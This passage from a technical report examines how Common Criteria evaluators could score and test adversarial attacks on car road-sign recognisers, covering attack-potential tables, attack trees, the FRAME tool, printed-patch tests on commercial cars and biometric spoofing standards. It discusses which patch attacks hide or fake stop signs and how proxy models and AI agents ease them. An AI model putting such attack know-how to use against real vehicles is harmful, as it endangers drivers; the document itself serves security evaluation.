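Until the new table appears, an evaluator would have to use the generic one. The first attacker in the table below is proficient in machine learning, works for a month with public information and ordinary equipment, and has easy access to a car with the recogniser. The second is an expert who has the same time and access, but has obtained the secret weights and uses specialised equipment. The third is a layman who prints a patch that someone else has published for this recogniser.

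| Attack | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Access | Equipment | Total | AVA_VAN levels the product can still meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proficient attacker, public information | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 | none |
| Expert with secret weights | 4 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 22 | 1 to 4 |
| Layman with a published patch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | none |

The 7 points for knowledge apply if the developer restricts the weights to one team. If only a few individuals can see the weights, they count as critical and score 11 points. The total then rises to 26 and the product can pass at level 5, although the attacker has done the same work with the same result.

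If the first patch works, the product fails and the evaluator does not need to rate the second. The developer gets credit for keeping the weights secret only if every lower-scoring attack fails. One such attack uses a proxy model, a copy that the attacker trains on similar photographs, to design the patch. Yamaguchi cites research in which adversarial examples made on a proxy typically fooled the original model too. If that holds for this recogniser, the attack needs no secret knowledge, and the expert's score falls from 22 to 15.

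The generic scores also conflict with the drafters' risk levels. The drafters want a product for autonomous driving to face an attacker with full knowledge, but in the generic table an attack that needs critical knowledge can score 26 points and so not count against the product even at level 5. The editors could resolve this by giving few points for knowledge of the model. This would be reasonable, since a car maker ships the weights in every vehicle and an owner can try to extract them.

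At the low end, by contrast, the scoring is stricter than the drafters' approach. A proficient attacker who trains a patch in a month scores 8, which is within a Basic attacker's reach, so a product must withstand the attack even at level 1. The drafters would have the laboratory disregard trained patches when the risk is low. Either the new table has to give more points for training a patch, or "low" has to mean something weaker than AVA_VAN 1. It is also unclear how the drafters would treat the layman who uses the published patch and does no training.

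### An attack that someone else can repeat

The layman's score of 1 shows a weakness in the generic table, which does not separate finding an attack from repeating it. The same patch therefore scores 22 points before the expert publishes it and 1 point afterwards. The car maker cannot tell from either score how much protection is left once the first attacker has succeeded.

The smart-card table scores the two stages separately. It shows what this separation would change, although it was not designed for cars. The calculation below assumes that, to repeat the attack, a layman prints the finished patch on an ordinary printer and sticks it on a sign within an hour. He needs only standard equipment, which is worth 2 points. The attackers use fewer than ten copies of the product, so access adds no points.

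| Attack | Finding | Repeating | Total | Resistant to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proficient attacker, public information | 6 | 2 | 8 | none |
| Expert with secret weights, one patch fits every car | 15 | 2 | 17 | Basic |
| Expert with secret weights, each car needs a new patch | 15 | 17 | 32 | High |
| Layman with a published patch | 1 | 2 | 3 | none |

The expert earns 15 points for finding the attack: 3 for time, 5 for expertise, 4 for knowledge and 3 for equipment. The product could have passed at level 4 under the generic table, but here it can pass only at levels 1 and 2, because the second attacker needs neither the weights nor the skill. Rating the weights as critical would add only 2 points, and the product would still resist only Basic attackers.

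If the attacker has to repeat the optimisation for every car, the second stage scores 6 for time, 4 for expertise, 3 for knowledge and 4 for equipment. The total nearly doubles, and the product can pass at level 5. An evaluator of road-sign recognisers would therefore need to test whether a patch made for one car works on another with different software. Research on proxy models suggests that a patch may well carry over, so a maker may not benefit from giving each model year its own network.

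The same test would show how long a published patch stays dangerous. If the maker updates the network every three weeks, old patches stop working after each update, and a new patch takes a month to make, then the attacker has no window of opportunity and the evaluator should treat the attack as infeasible. If old patches still work after retraining, frequent updates give the maker no advantage.

### When AI tools do the work

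AI tools that write code and run experiments could lower the scores for two of the five factors, elapsed time and expertise. Someone who knows little about neural networks might ask an AI agent to find a patch-training program, adapt it to a recogniser and fix the errors. Because the evaluator rates the easiest route, the rating takes such tools into account even if the laboratory did the work by hand.

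If an agent lets a layman train the patch for the first attack in a day, the score drops from 8 to 1, but the product fails either way. An agent makes more difference to the attack with secret weights. If it lets a proficient attacker do the expert's work in a week, the score falls from 22 to 16 and the product can pass only up to level 3. If it lets a layman do the work in a day, the score is 12, which is enough only for levels 1 and 2.

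The remaining 12 points come from knowledge (7), equipment (4) and access (1). A laboratory that expects AI tools to improve should check these scores most carefully, because the product's resistance will depend on them. The 7 points for knowledge would also be lost if an agent could build a good proxy model from public photographs.

The evaluator would also have to decide what kind of equipment an AI agent is. An agent that anybody can subscribe to is standard equipment and adds no points. The generic table treats equipment whose distribution is controlled as bespoke, which adds 7 points. If an AI company offered its strongest model only to vetted customers, an attack that required that model could score 7 points more than one that worked with a public model. The difference would disappear once the company opened access or a public model became as capable.

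People who run the evaluation schemes are discussing the problem. ICCC's *AI Cybersecurity Evaluation*, the description of a panel in Rome, lists the calculation of attack potential among the things that AI is reshaping, and also mentions the risk that evaluators lose their own skills. According to ICCC's *A New Way (Undiscovered) to Evaluate, Certify and Maintain Products*, Gaetano Cavarretta and Massimiliano Orazi of Italy's national cybersecurity agency warned that attackers look for new vulnerabilities by using AI to compare a program before and after a security update, which they can do within minutes.

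Neither description reports a measurement, and the Italian example concerns ordinary software. To set points for attacks on image recognition, the editors would need trials in which AI agents attack published defences, with records of the time, cost and human help each attack took. The trials would have to include people of different skill levels, since the table scores the expertise an attacker still needs. Counting the defences that agents can break would not be enough, because a specialist may have spent days preparing the agent's instructions.

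The results would also go out of date quickly. A recogniser that passed at level 4 with 22 points could fall to 12 within the five years that an EUCC certificate may last, without any change to the car. The certification body could order a reassessment, but only after someone noticed that attacks had become easier.

### Attack trees

A points table rates one attack at a time, while an attack tree shows the routes to one goal in a single diagram, with the goal at the root and the steps towards it on the branches. Yamaguchi extended attack trees to adversarial examples and tested the method on a road-sign recogniser, a system that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays, and a classifier of fashion items.

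For the stop sign, the root is "misread the stop sign". The branches divide attacks into physical and digital, then by whether the attacker can compute the pattern in one step or needs many, and by how much the attacker knows. Each branch ends in a scenario that combines a method for making the adversarial example with the ordinary steps needed to use it. In a sticker attack, for example, the attacker must get information about the model and put the stickers on the sign.

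The calculation runs from the ends of the branches to the root:

- method = measured error rate × ease of use
- scenario = best method × the probabilities of all the ordinary steps, multiplied together
- each higher branch = the weighted sum of the branches below it

The error rates come from experiments, and the analyst supplies the other values. Yamaguchi scored ease of use at 0.9 for methods in a well-known software library and 0.7 for the rest. The ordinary steps had probabilities between 0.01 and 0.1. Where attackers could query the system, white-box attacks had a weight of 0.1, attacks through a proxy model 0.3 and attacks through repeated queries 0.6. Each system was tested against the attacks on 50 images.

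The tree for road signs had 68 nodes and seven scenarios, and the attack probability at the root was 0.0000539, or roughly 1 in 18,500. This figure depends heavily on the assigned values. Suppose a sticker method fools the recogniser every time. Multiplying by 0.7 for ease of use, 0.01 for getting the model information and 0.1 for placing the stickers gives 0.0007, and the white-box weight reduces this to 0.00007. An analyst who thought the model information was ten times easier to get would get a figure ten times higher, even though the error rate, the measured part of the calculation, was the same.

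The method also gives ready-made tools less weight than Common Criteria does. Moving an attack method into a software library raises its value from 0.7 to 0.9, which makes the attack about 30% more likely. In IPA's example, a ready-made tool cut the score from 12 to 3 and turned a pass into a fail. The larger effect seems more realistic, since a tool that anyone can download removes most of the need for expertise.

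Yamaguchi's count of queries is more directly useful for a table of attack potential because it is based on the route that needs the fewest queries, not on an average. A black-box attack on the road-sign recogniser needed at least 215 queries, and the attacker reached that minimum by training a proxy on a public dataset. At one photograph a minute, 215 queries take less than four hours, which scores no points for time in the generic table.

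Yamaguchi tried four defences on the fashion classifier, whose attack probability was 0.00105 without any. Surprisingly, adversarial training, which means training the model on attacked images, raised the probability by about half, to 0.00158. It stopped the white-box attacks and reduced the error rate of most proxy attacks to zero, but one query-based method in the easiest scenario became more successful.

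Making query access harder halved the probability. Blocking any account that exceeded the calculated minimum number of queries cut it to about 1/37, and combining blocking with adversarial training cut it to about 1/80.

The result on adversarial training comes from 50 images and one classifier, so it may not apply to other products. It does show that a defence can help against the attacks a developer has in mind while making the product easier to break with other attacks. A Common Criteria evaluator would catch this, because a product fails if a single attack below the threshold succeeds.

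The result on blocking depends more on its assumptions. Yamaguchi set the probability of every attack that exceeds the query limit to zero, which assumes nobody opens a second account. The limit would not protect a recogniser in a car, because the car's owner can make as many queries as he likes.

The weighted sum also hides information that a certificate should include. If white-box attackers always succeed but have a weight of 0.1, they add at most 0.1 to the result. A buyer who expects a determined attacker needs to know that white-box attacks succeed, and can learn this from the tree only if the certificate shows its branches as well as the figure at the root.

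### The FRAME risk framework

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) describes an automated tool for people who know their own system well but have no training in adversarial machine learning. The owner chooses one type of attacker, such as an employee or a customer, and fills in a questionnaire about the system, how an attacker could reach it and how much harm a failure would cause. The tool then ranks a fixed list of attacks, including adversarial examples, data poisoning and theft of training data.

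For each attack, FRAME multiplies the scores for all the conditions the attack needs, each between 0 and 1. It takes the logarithm of the product and rescales it so that the easiest attack on the list gets 1 and the hardest gets 0. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum, the method resembles the Common Criteria table more than it first appears: each difficulty adds a penalty to a total. It then combines this feasibility with the success rate of similar attacks in published research:

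- likelihood, digital or physical = feasibility × published success rate
- overall likelihood = 1 − (1 − digital likelihood) × (1 − physical likelihood)
- risk = 10 × overall likelihood × impact, up to a maximum of 10

Suppose the patch has a physical feasibility of 0.6 and a published success rate of 50%, so its physical likelihood is 0.3. The digital version has a success rate of 90%, but its feasibility is only 0.1 because the attacker would have to get inside the car's electronics, so its likelihood is 0.09. The combined likelihood is 1 − 0.7 × 0.91, or about 0.36. If the owner's answers produce an impact of 0.9, the risk score is 3.3.

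The table mainly adds impact to attack potential, as risk assessments under ISO/SAE 21434 do. In Common Criteria, the choice of AVA_VAN level has to reflect the possible harm before the evaluation begins.

The success rates come from a dataset that Shapira and colleagues built from papers published since 2010 in prominent journals and conferences. They used ChatGPT-4o to extract the attacks, then checked 50 randomly chosen records by hand and rated their average accuracy at 0.8. If the dataset has no record of the same attack on a similar system, FRAME widens the search in steps and gives the looser matches less weight.

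Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications, so image recognition is better covered than most fields. White-box attacks make up about 55% of the vision records. Digital attacks succeeded more often than physical ones in every field that had both, which supports the plan in ISO/IEC 25959 to separate them. The success rates are probably too high, since researchers tend to publish attacks that work, but they may be too low for a recogniser whose particular weakness nobody has studied.

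Shapira and colleagues tested FRAME on six real applications, including an email security system and one that scores customer feedback for online shops, and report that its rankings closely matched experts' analysis. This is reassuring for an owner who can't hire such experts, but it doesn't show that the success rates are correct, because the experts may have relied on the same published research.

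FRAME also sets some risk scores to zero, including those of white-box attacks when the attacker sees only the system's final decision. That is reasonable when the attacker is a customer of an online service, but riskier for a car, where a leak of the weights would make the attack possible. Common Criteria adds points for the secret knowledge such an attack needs and keeps the attack in the evaluation.

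FRAME can't serve as the basis for a certificate because it rescales feasibility. The easiest attack on the list gets a feasibility of 1 however well the maker has protected the car, and adding a new attack can change the scores of all the others. A laboratory therefore couldn't set a pass mark, though a car maker could use the ranking to decide which weakness to repair first.

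## Penetration testing a perception model under Common Criteria

According to IPA's guide, an evaluator's vulnerability analysis has six steps. The evaluator identifies areas of concern, searches for vulnerabilities, applies the assumptions in the security target, plans and scores attacks, runs penetration tests, and decides whether the product passes.

### From areas of concern to attacks

An area of concern is a part of the design that the evaluator wants to examine more closely. The evaluator finds these areas by reading the developer's documents. The evaluation assurance level (EAL), a package of requirements numbered from 1 to 7, determines how much material the evaluator receives. At EAL 1 the evaluator sees only descriptions of the product's external interfaces. EAL 2 adds the internal design, and EAL 4 adds the source code.

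Source code helps an evaluator less with a neural network than with ordinary software. A reviewer can find a missing length check by reading a program, but can't read through a network's parameters and find the weakness that makes it classify a stop sign with an adversarial patch as a speed limit sign, because that weakness comes from the interaction of a huge number of them. The evaluator of a road-sign recogniser therefore depends more on published attacks and testing.

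IPA suggests searching public sources for the product's type, similar products, any product it derives from, and the technology it uses. Here that would mean searching for "traffic sign recognition", competitors' names, and the published network that the developer started from, if there was one. If the search turns up a weakness in another product, the evaluator should suspect the same weakness in this one. This advice suits neural networks, since an adversarial patch made for one model often fools another.

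IPA also lists six categories of weakness to consider for each security function and interface, and applies them to a password check. For the road-sign recogniser, they might produce this list:

| Category | Suspected weakness |
|---|---|
| Known problems of this type of product | A printed patch hides a stop sign or changes its label |
| Bypassing | An attacker reads the weights directly from a memory chip |
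| Tampering | An attacker replaces the model file during a software update |
| Direct attack | An attacker shows the camera thousands of trial patterns |
| Monitoring | An attacker records the network's scores inside the car and uses them to train a proxy model |
| Misuse | The manual doesn't warn that a certain setting switches off the patch filter |

If the developer has a countermeasure, the evaluator checks that someone has tested it and then searches it for weaknesses. For a patch filter, this search amounts to an adaptive attack.

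The evaluator next excludes weaknesses that cannot arise if the assumptions in the security target hold, and those that affect none of the functions claimed there. If the developer claims only that the recogniser reads speed limits, the product cannot fail the evaluation because of a patch that hides a stop sign.

For the remaining weaknesses, the evaluator plans attacks and estimates their scores. An attack that is obviously too difficult for the assumed attacker needs no test. After a successful test, the evaluator recalculates the score from the effort the attack took, including planning, and compares it with the threshold. If an attack estimated to take a month took only two days, its score for time falls from 4 points to 1, which can decide the verdict.

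### Thousands of papers to search

BSI's proposal counts roughly 2,750 papers on adversarial attacks from 2022 to 2024, against 57 on buffer overflows. An evaluator also has to search 613 papers with "poisoning attacks" (attacks that corrupt the training data) in the title and 568 with "deep learning privacy". Spending ten minutes on each of these 3,931 machine-learning papers would take about 655 hours, or sixteen working weeks. The proposal's drafters expect a low-assurance evaluation to take a few months in total.

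Attack potential is meant to shorten the list of published attacks the evaluator has to consider. The evaluator estimates each attack's score and excludes the attack if the score exceeds what the product has to resist. An attack that takes an expert (6 points) a month (4 points) scores at least 10. The evaluator would exclude it at AVA_VAN levels 1 and 2, where the product has to resist only attacks of up to 9 points, and keep it from level 3 upwards.

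The filter saves less time than this suggests, because before scoring an attack the evaluator has to find out how long it took and what it required. An abstract that gives only a success rate doesn't provide that information. The score may also have fallen since publication if someone has put a finished tool online.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, made a similar selection before testing commercial cars. They found six works that had fooled sign recognition in the physical world with patches or posters. Four of these had shown that their attacks also worked on models not used to design them, and three of those four attacks could hide a real sign. The team tested these three, RP2, SIB and FTE, on the cars.

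A shortlist this small is manageable, but the published success rates turned out to be a poor guide to which attack would work:

| Attack | Success on other models, according to its original paper | Result on four commercial cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | hid the stop sign from one car |
| SIB | 46.1% | hid the stop sign from the same car |
| FTE | 89.8% | no effect |

An evaluator with time for only one attack would probably have chosen FTE and found nothing. Filtering attacks by reported success is different from filtering them by effort, and it would have removed the attack with the lowest reported success even though that attack worked.

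### Printed patches on four commercial cars

Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars from model years 2023 and 2024, all from brands among the fifteen best-selling in the United States. One car could recognise only stop signs, two only speed limit signs, and one both. The researchers had no access to the cars' software. They designed each patch using two public object detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, then printed it, stuck it on a sign and drove past.

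None of the three original teams had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with advice from those teams. Under the original conditions, the rebuilt attacks succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, against published figures of 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8%. RP2 and FTE performed nearly the same as published, and SIB was much stronger. An evaluator would have to rebuild the attacks too, and the effort would count towards the attack's score.

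The 30 tests covered three attacks, two public detectors and five combinations of car and sign type, with three drives per test. The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. The patches had no effect in 28 tests. In the other two, an RP2 patch designed on Faster R-CNN and an SIB patch designed on YOLO v5 each hid the stop sign from the same car on all three drives. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% against models that the attackers had not used to design the patches.

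Earlier tests on real cars had each covered only one model. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs designed without access to the car's software consistently fooled its sign recognition in real driving. FTE's inventors also fooled one commercial car, whose model they did not identify. Both results show that such attacks can work, but after Wang and colleagues' tests it would be wrong to expect the same result on another car.

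The reach of the newer results is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues estimate that they apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They count all sales of the five brands from which they drew the four cars, and so assume that one model represents everything its brand sells. They also keep each car's identity secret under an agreement with the manufacturers, so an owner of one of the five candidate models can't find out whether that model missed the stop sign, and an outside laboratory can't repeat the test.

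Under Common Criteria, the verdict on the vulnerable car would depend on how the evaluator scores the attack, which needed no inside knowledge and no access to the car before the test. If the evaluator judges that the work takes an expert a month with standard equipment, the attack scores 10 and the car can pass at AVA_VAN 1 and 2. If a proficient person could do the same work in a month, the attack scores 7 and the car fails at every level.

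### How often an attack has to succeed

Many conventional attacks either work or don't. If an evaluator finds a way to log in without a password, one demonstration is enough, and the product fails if the attack is within the assumed attacker's reach. Attacks on an image recogniser are harder to judge, because no known model withstands every altered picture, and a patch that works at noon may fail at dusk. No recogniser could pass at any level if a single misread frame counted as a successful attack, but the laboratory also can't dismiss every misreading as bad luck, since then none would fail.

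The security target therefore has to specify a success rate. For example, a requirement for the road-sign recogniser could be that the driver still sees the correct sign on at least 90% of approaches, in daylight and at 25 to 35 miles per hour, when a patch covers up to 5% of the sign. A patch would break this requirement if it succeeded on more than 10% of those approaches.

Three drives are too few to check such a figure. An attack that works on half of all approaches has a one-in-eight chance of failing three times in a row. Wang and colleagues argue that they cannot calculate the statistical significance of a single test because every set of three drives gave the same result, so the variance was zero. They also think a few more drives would not have changed anything. However, the exact binomial calculation doesn't require a variance estimate. At 95% confidence, three failures out of three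 are compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%, and three successes with a rate as low as 37%.

The number of drives needed rises quickly as the permitted rate falls. Wang and colleagues took a little over two hours to complete 42 drives with one car, including changing the signs, or about three minutes per drive.

| Highest success rate allowed | Drives needed, with no successful attack, for 95% confidence | Time at three minutes a drive |
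|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | about 1.5 hours |
| 5% | 59 | about 3 hours |
| 1% | 299 | about 15 hours |

These times are for one patch, so testing twelve patches against the 1% limit would take 180 hours of driving. Most of that driving would be unnecessary for a weak product, since a few drives are enough to detect a patch that clearly exceeds the limit.

The rule in the table can also fail a product that meets the limit. Suppose a patch has a true success rate of 5% of approaches, well within a 10% limit. In 29 drives it will still succeed at least once about 77% of the time, and the product will fail. The laboratory can allow a few successes if it runs more drives, but this has to be written into the security target or the test procedure beforehand. Otherwise the evaluator and the developer will argue about whether to allow a success after it has happened.

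The right limit depends on the attacker's aim. In ISO/IEC's example of the pass number, an attacker who could keep guessing would eventually succeed despite the small chance per guess. A patch on a public sign gets a new attempt with every passing car, with no further effort from the attacker. If 1,000 cars with the same recogniser pass each day, a patch that works on 1% of approaches misleads about ten of them. Someone who wants to harm one particular driver on one particular evening gets a single attempt, so a 1% success rate is close to useless to him. A security target that gives only a percentage leaves unclear which of these attackers the developer had in mind.

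### Test conditions

Wang and colleagues drove on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons between 1 and 4 pm, with the light between 25,000 and 30,000 lux. They started each drive about 50 metres from the sign and drove at 5 miles per hour, the limit on the roof. They report that 30 drives per test would have taken at least ten hours and that the light would have changed too much in that time. An indoor track would hold the light steady but might not represent a road. A laboratory that repeats the test under one kind of light also learns nothing about how the model performs in rain or under headlights.

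The low speed could have affected the results. At 5 miles per hour, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, and at 30 miles per hour less than 4. Suppose a patch has a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second, independently of the others, and the car shows the sign after recognising it even once. The patch then has to work in every second of the approach, which would happen on about 10% of approaches at the lower speed and 68% at the higher one. Some of the 28 tests with no effect might therefore have come out differently on an ordinary road.

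The security target also has to define what counts as a misreading. Wang and colleagues tested patches that hide a sign, so a driver would notice only that a symbol was missing. The patch in the running example makes the car read a stop sign as a speed limit, and the car may read the sign correctly from 40 metres but wrongly from 10. Wang and colleagues point out that the outcome then depends on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one. If the earlier reading stays, the attacker has to cause the error from far away. If it is replaced, a speed limit display shows whatever the car reads in the last few metres, and for a stop sign the driver may see both symbols, together or in turn. The requirement should specify whether showing both counts as a correct reading.

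### The bare network and the finished car

This problem stems from a design feature that Wang and colleagues call spatial memorisation. They parked each car in front of a sign, showed the sign for 1 or 3 seconds, hid it for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the spot. In every run, three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had driven past it, whereas the tracking software in earlier research typically keeps an object for no more than about 3 seconds. The fourth car never kept the sign in memory.

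For an attacker who wants to hide a sign, memory is an obstacle. The patch has to fool the car during every stretch of the approach that is long enough for the car to store the sign. For an attacker who wants the car to see a fake sign, memory helps, because fooling the car in one stretch is enough. Wang and colleagues express this in two formulas:

- hidden sign = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ
- fake sign = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

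Here f₁ to fₘ are the attack's success rates in the successive stretches. The number of stretches, m, is d/(v × t), where d is the distance from which the car normally recognises the sign, v is the car's speed and t is the time the car needs to store a sign. With a 50% success rate in each of five stretches, an attack that hides a sign succeeds on 3% of approaches, and one that makes a fake sign appear succeeds on 97%. The usual average over all frames gives 50% for both.

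Wang and colleagues then measured printed white-box attacks outdoors at distances of up to 30 metres and calculated how well the attacks would work against a car with such a memory. The calculated figures are averages over speeds of 25 to 35 miles per hour and storage times of 0.05 to 1 second.

| Attack that hides a stop sign | Average success against the bare network | Calculated success against a car with memory |
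|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP2 worked almost every time beyond 20 metres but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres, so the car would usually recognise the sign shortly before reaching it. FTE's success rate was lowest between 15 and 20 metres, at 3.1%. An evaluator who tested only the network could rate either attack fairly successful, although the driver would nearly always see the sign.

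The formulas probably underestimate how often hiding attacks succeed. Multiplying the rates treats each stretch as an independent attempt, but a car sees the patch at nearly the same angle in neighbouring stretches, so a patch that fools it in one will often fool it in the next. The same dependence probably makes the calculated rates for fake signs somewhat too high.

Memory also doesn't explain all of the results on the four cars. The car without memory resisted all six patches, and the car that missed the stop sign has it. Wang and colleagues call memory one potential major factor and leave the reasons for that car's weakness to later research. The results may vary because the cars' networks differ from the public ones by different amounts, but nobody outside the manufacturers can check.

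The same memory raised the risk from fake signs. With white-box access, SIB's fake stop sign would succeed on 87.6% of approaches, compared with 45.1% for the version that hides a real sign. Against networks that the attacker had not used in the design, the rates were 64.2% for faking and 12.4% for hiding. In both settings, however, the average over frames made hiding look easier than faking. A developer whose security target covers only hidden signs would get full credit for the memory without having to mention fake signs.

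### Where to draw the boundary

These differences make the choice of target of evaluation as important as the choice of attacks. If the target is the network alone, a laboratory can test it on thousands of altered photographs overnight, and a supplier who sells the same network to several car makers needs only one evaluation. However, a driver would learn little from the certificate. The result might be too harsh for hidden signs and too lenient for fake ones, because the target would exclude the memory that accounts for the difference.

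If the target includes the camera, the network, the memory and the dashboard display, the evaluator tests what the driver relies on. This takes real cars and many hours of driving, and each new version of the memory software may require another round of testing even if the network stays the same. A certificate for the network alone would remain valid after such a change, although the car might now react differently to the same adversarial patch.

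Map data raises the same question. No map contained the signs on the car park roof, so the cars could not have looked them up. Wang and colleagues found thirteen brands with camera-based sign recognition. For twelve of them, including those they tested, official sources mentioned only the camera. If a maker added a map to catch hidden signs, the map would have to be inside the boundary for the evaluation to count it, and the evaluator would then test whether an attacker can alter the map.

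A laboratory can combine the approaches by searching for patches on the bare network, where each attempt takes little effort, and then trying the best ones on the car. It should base its verdict on the car tests. If the developer provides the real network, the laboratory doesn't have to rely on public detectors as Wang and colleagues did. Searching on the bare network could still miss attacks that exploit only the memory, so someone has to look for those separately.

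### Attacking the model or its assets

In the tests described so far, the evaluator attacks the model itself with images designed to mislead it. CLR Labs (Cabinet Louis Reynaud), a French laboratory, proposes another approach. Biometric Update's *CLR Labs wins funding to support biometrics, IAD, digital wallet standardization* reports that the laboratory receives French government funding for its work on standards for biometrics, digital identity and AI. ICCC's programme for 1 October 2026 listed Ilyes Azouani, who directs CLR Labs' AI testing laboratory, as the speaker on the proposal.

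*Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (ICCC, 2026) describes a modular protection profile for machine-learning systems of any purpose. According to the paper, the current state of the art is to exploit the model itself, whereas CLR Labs applies vulnerability analysis and traditional penetration testing to the system's AI-specific assets. CLR Labs relies on prEN 18282, a draft European standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems, to define these assets. The May 2026 draft lists them in a binding annex (CEN-CENELEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026).

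For the road-sign recogniser, the assets would presumably include the weights and the training photographs. The evaluator would try to copy the weights out of the car, replace them with a manipulated version, or add altered photographs to the training set. Evaluators know how to score these ordinary penetration tests. The tests also avoid much of the verdict problem, because the evaluator either gets the weights or doesn't, so the security target needs no success rate. One protection profile could serve cars, cameras and face scanners, since all of them have weights to protect.

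A car could pass all these tests and still miss a patched stop sign, because an attacker who puts a sticker on a public sign copies nothing and changes nothing inside the car. Wang and colleagues had neither the weights nor the training data of the car they fooled. Protecting those assets would have prevented white-box attacks, but not the two patches that worked. If the profile also lists the correctness of the recogniser's output as an asset, the patch is back in scope, and the evaluation again needs a success rate and test conditions.

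Asset protection matters more for attacks that reach many cars at once. Someone who replaces the model file on the manufacturer's update server could make every car misread every stop sign without placing an adversarial patch on any of them. A buyer of road-sign recognisers would want tests of both asset protection and resistance to patches, and should check which a certificate reports, because "resistant to attackers with Moderate attack potential" could describe the result of either.

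The French proposal is meant to apply more widely. In 2025 ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, set up a working group with French evaluation laboratories and other organisations on products that contain an AI model. ICCC's *French Proposal for Evaluating Products Integrating AI* (2026) describes the group's generic approaches, which build on the Common Criteria "with some extensions" and are not tied to a particular use case or evaluation level. Julie Chuzel of ANSSI and Renaud Squelard of the testing company Serma were due to present the proposal.

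The proposal has a national agency's backing and draws on the experience of several laboratories, while CLR Labs' profile comes from one. The mention of extensions suggests that the group found the existing requirements insufficient for AI. ANSSI is now seeking international approval. Without it, laboratories in two countries could test the same recogniser by different methods and reach different verdicts.

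A laboratory can use a generic method to plan and document an attack on any AI product, but the acceptable attack success rate differs between a car and a supermarket till. The test conditions and limits for road-sign recognisers therefore still have to be chosen. They would be better set in a protection profile than in each maker's security target, because every maker claiming conformance would then face the same lighting, speeds and limit on missed signs.

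## Spoofing tests for biometric sensors under Common Criteria

Common Criteria laboratories already test fingerprint and face readers, which are also perception components, against deliberate deception. An evaluator repeatedly holds a photograph of the owner up to a phone or presses a moulded finger onto its sensor. The verdict depends on how much effort the fake took and how often it works. A test of patched road signs also needs to consider both effort and success rate.

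### Presentation attacks and their error rates

A presentation attack is an attempt to deceive a biometric sensor with an artefact such as a mask or a fake finger. The definition in ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2017) also covers human characteristics presented for the same purpose.

An attacker may want to pass for someone else or to avoid recognition. George (2023) describes a T-shirt attack for each goal. In the first, the attacker covers his own face and wears a shirt printed with another person's, so the camera reads the shirt. In the second, which comes from earlier research, an adversarial pattern on the shirt makes a person detector miss the wearer, much as a patch can hide a stop sign from a detector.

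ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the standard for measuring resistance to such attacks. In its current edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), testers can examine the spoof detector alone, the capture device, or the full system, which also compares the sample with the stored record of the user. They sort artefacts into species. A species, according to slides by the biometrics researcher Busch (2024), is a class of artefacts that share a production method but copy different people. Paper prints of ten faces, all made on the same printer, would be one species. The main error rates are:

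- attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) = the share of attacks with one species that the spoof detector takes for genuine
- bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) = the share of genuine presentations that the spoof detector takes for attacks
- impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) = the share of impostor attacks with one species that the full system accepts

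Testers calculate a separate error rate for each attack species because an average can hide a serious weakness. If a phone rejects 100 paper photographs but accepts all 10 masks, the pooled error rate is about 9%, even though every mask attack succeeded. Testers also have to report APCER alongside how often the detector rejects genuine users, since a detector that rejects everybody has an APCER of zero. The 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 30107-3 adds a relative version of IAPAR, which also accounts for how often the system rejects genuine users.

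A tester can't tell from IAPAR why a fake failed. The spoof detector may have caught it, or the photograph may not have looked enough like the owner. Similarly, when an iris camera fails to capture a fake eye, the tester may be unable to tell whether a liveness check or a quality check stopped it, according to the Czech standards database nlfnorm.cz. The difference should matter to the laboratory because a sharper photograph would pass the quality check but not necessarily the liveness check.

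### Adding a rating for effort

An error rate alone does not show how much time and expertise a fake required. ISO/IEC (2023) excludes vulnerability assessment from the scope of 30107-3, but a separate series, ISO/IEC 19989, covers it. BSI's *Information security criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems* describes Part 1 as a general framework with extra security requirements and evaluator tasks. Part 2 deals with recognition accuracy. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Information security — Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems* (2020), applies the Common Criteria to presentation attack detection. The evaluator can use attack potential to decide which fakes a product has to withstand.

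A worked-out scoring table is available from the Biometric Security international Technical Community (BIO-iTC), in which certification bodies, laboratories, manufacturers and academics write test requirements together. It appears in BIO-iTC's *Evaluation Activities for collaborative PP-Module for Biometric enrolment and verification* (2022):

| Factor | Levels, with points for finding / repeating the attack |
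|---|---|
| Elapsed time | within a day 0/0; within a week 1/2; within a fortnight 2/4; within a month 4/8; longer 8/16 |
| Expertise | layman 0/0; proficient 2/4; expert 4/8; multiple experts 8 (finding only) |
| Knowledge of the product | public 0; restricted 2; sensitive 4; critical 8 (finding only) |
| Access to the product | easy 0/0; moderate 2/4; difficult 4/8 |
| Access to the victim's features | without notice 0; briefly, without cooperation 2; with full cooperation 4 (repeating only) |
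| Equipment | standard 0/0; specialised 2/4; bespoke 4/8 |

Like the smart-card table, this one scores finding an attack separately from repeating it, and here the same level is always worth twice as many points for repeating. It also has a new row for the victim's features. A face photograph from the internet or a fingerprint left on a glass adds no points, because the attacker never has to meet the victim. A detailed 3D face scan adds 4 points, because it needs the victim's cooperation.

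An attack that scores below 10 points is within reach of a Basic attacker. A score of 10 to 19 requires an Enhanced-Basic attacker, 20 to 29 Moderate, 30 to 39 High, and 40 or more Beyond High.

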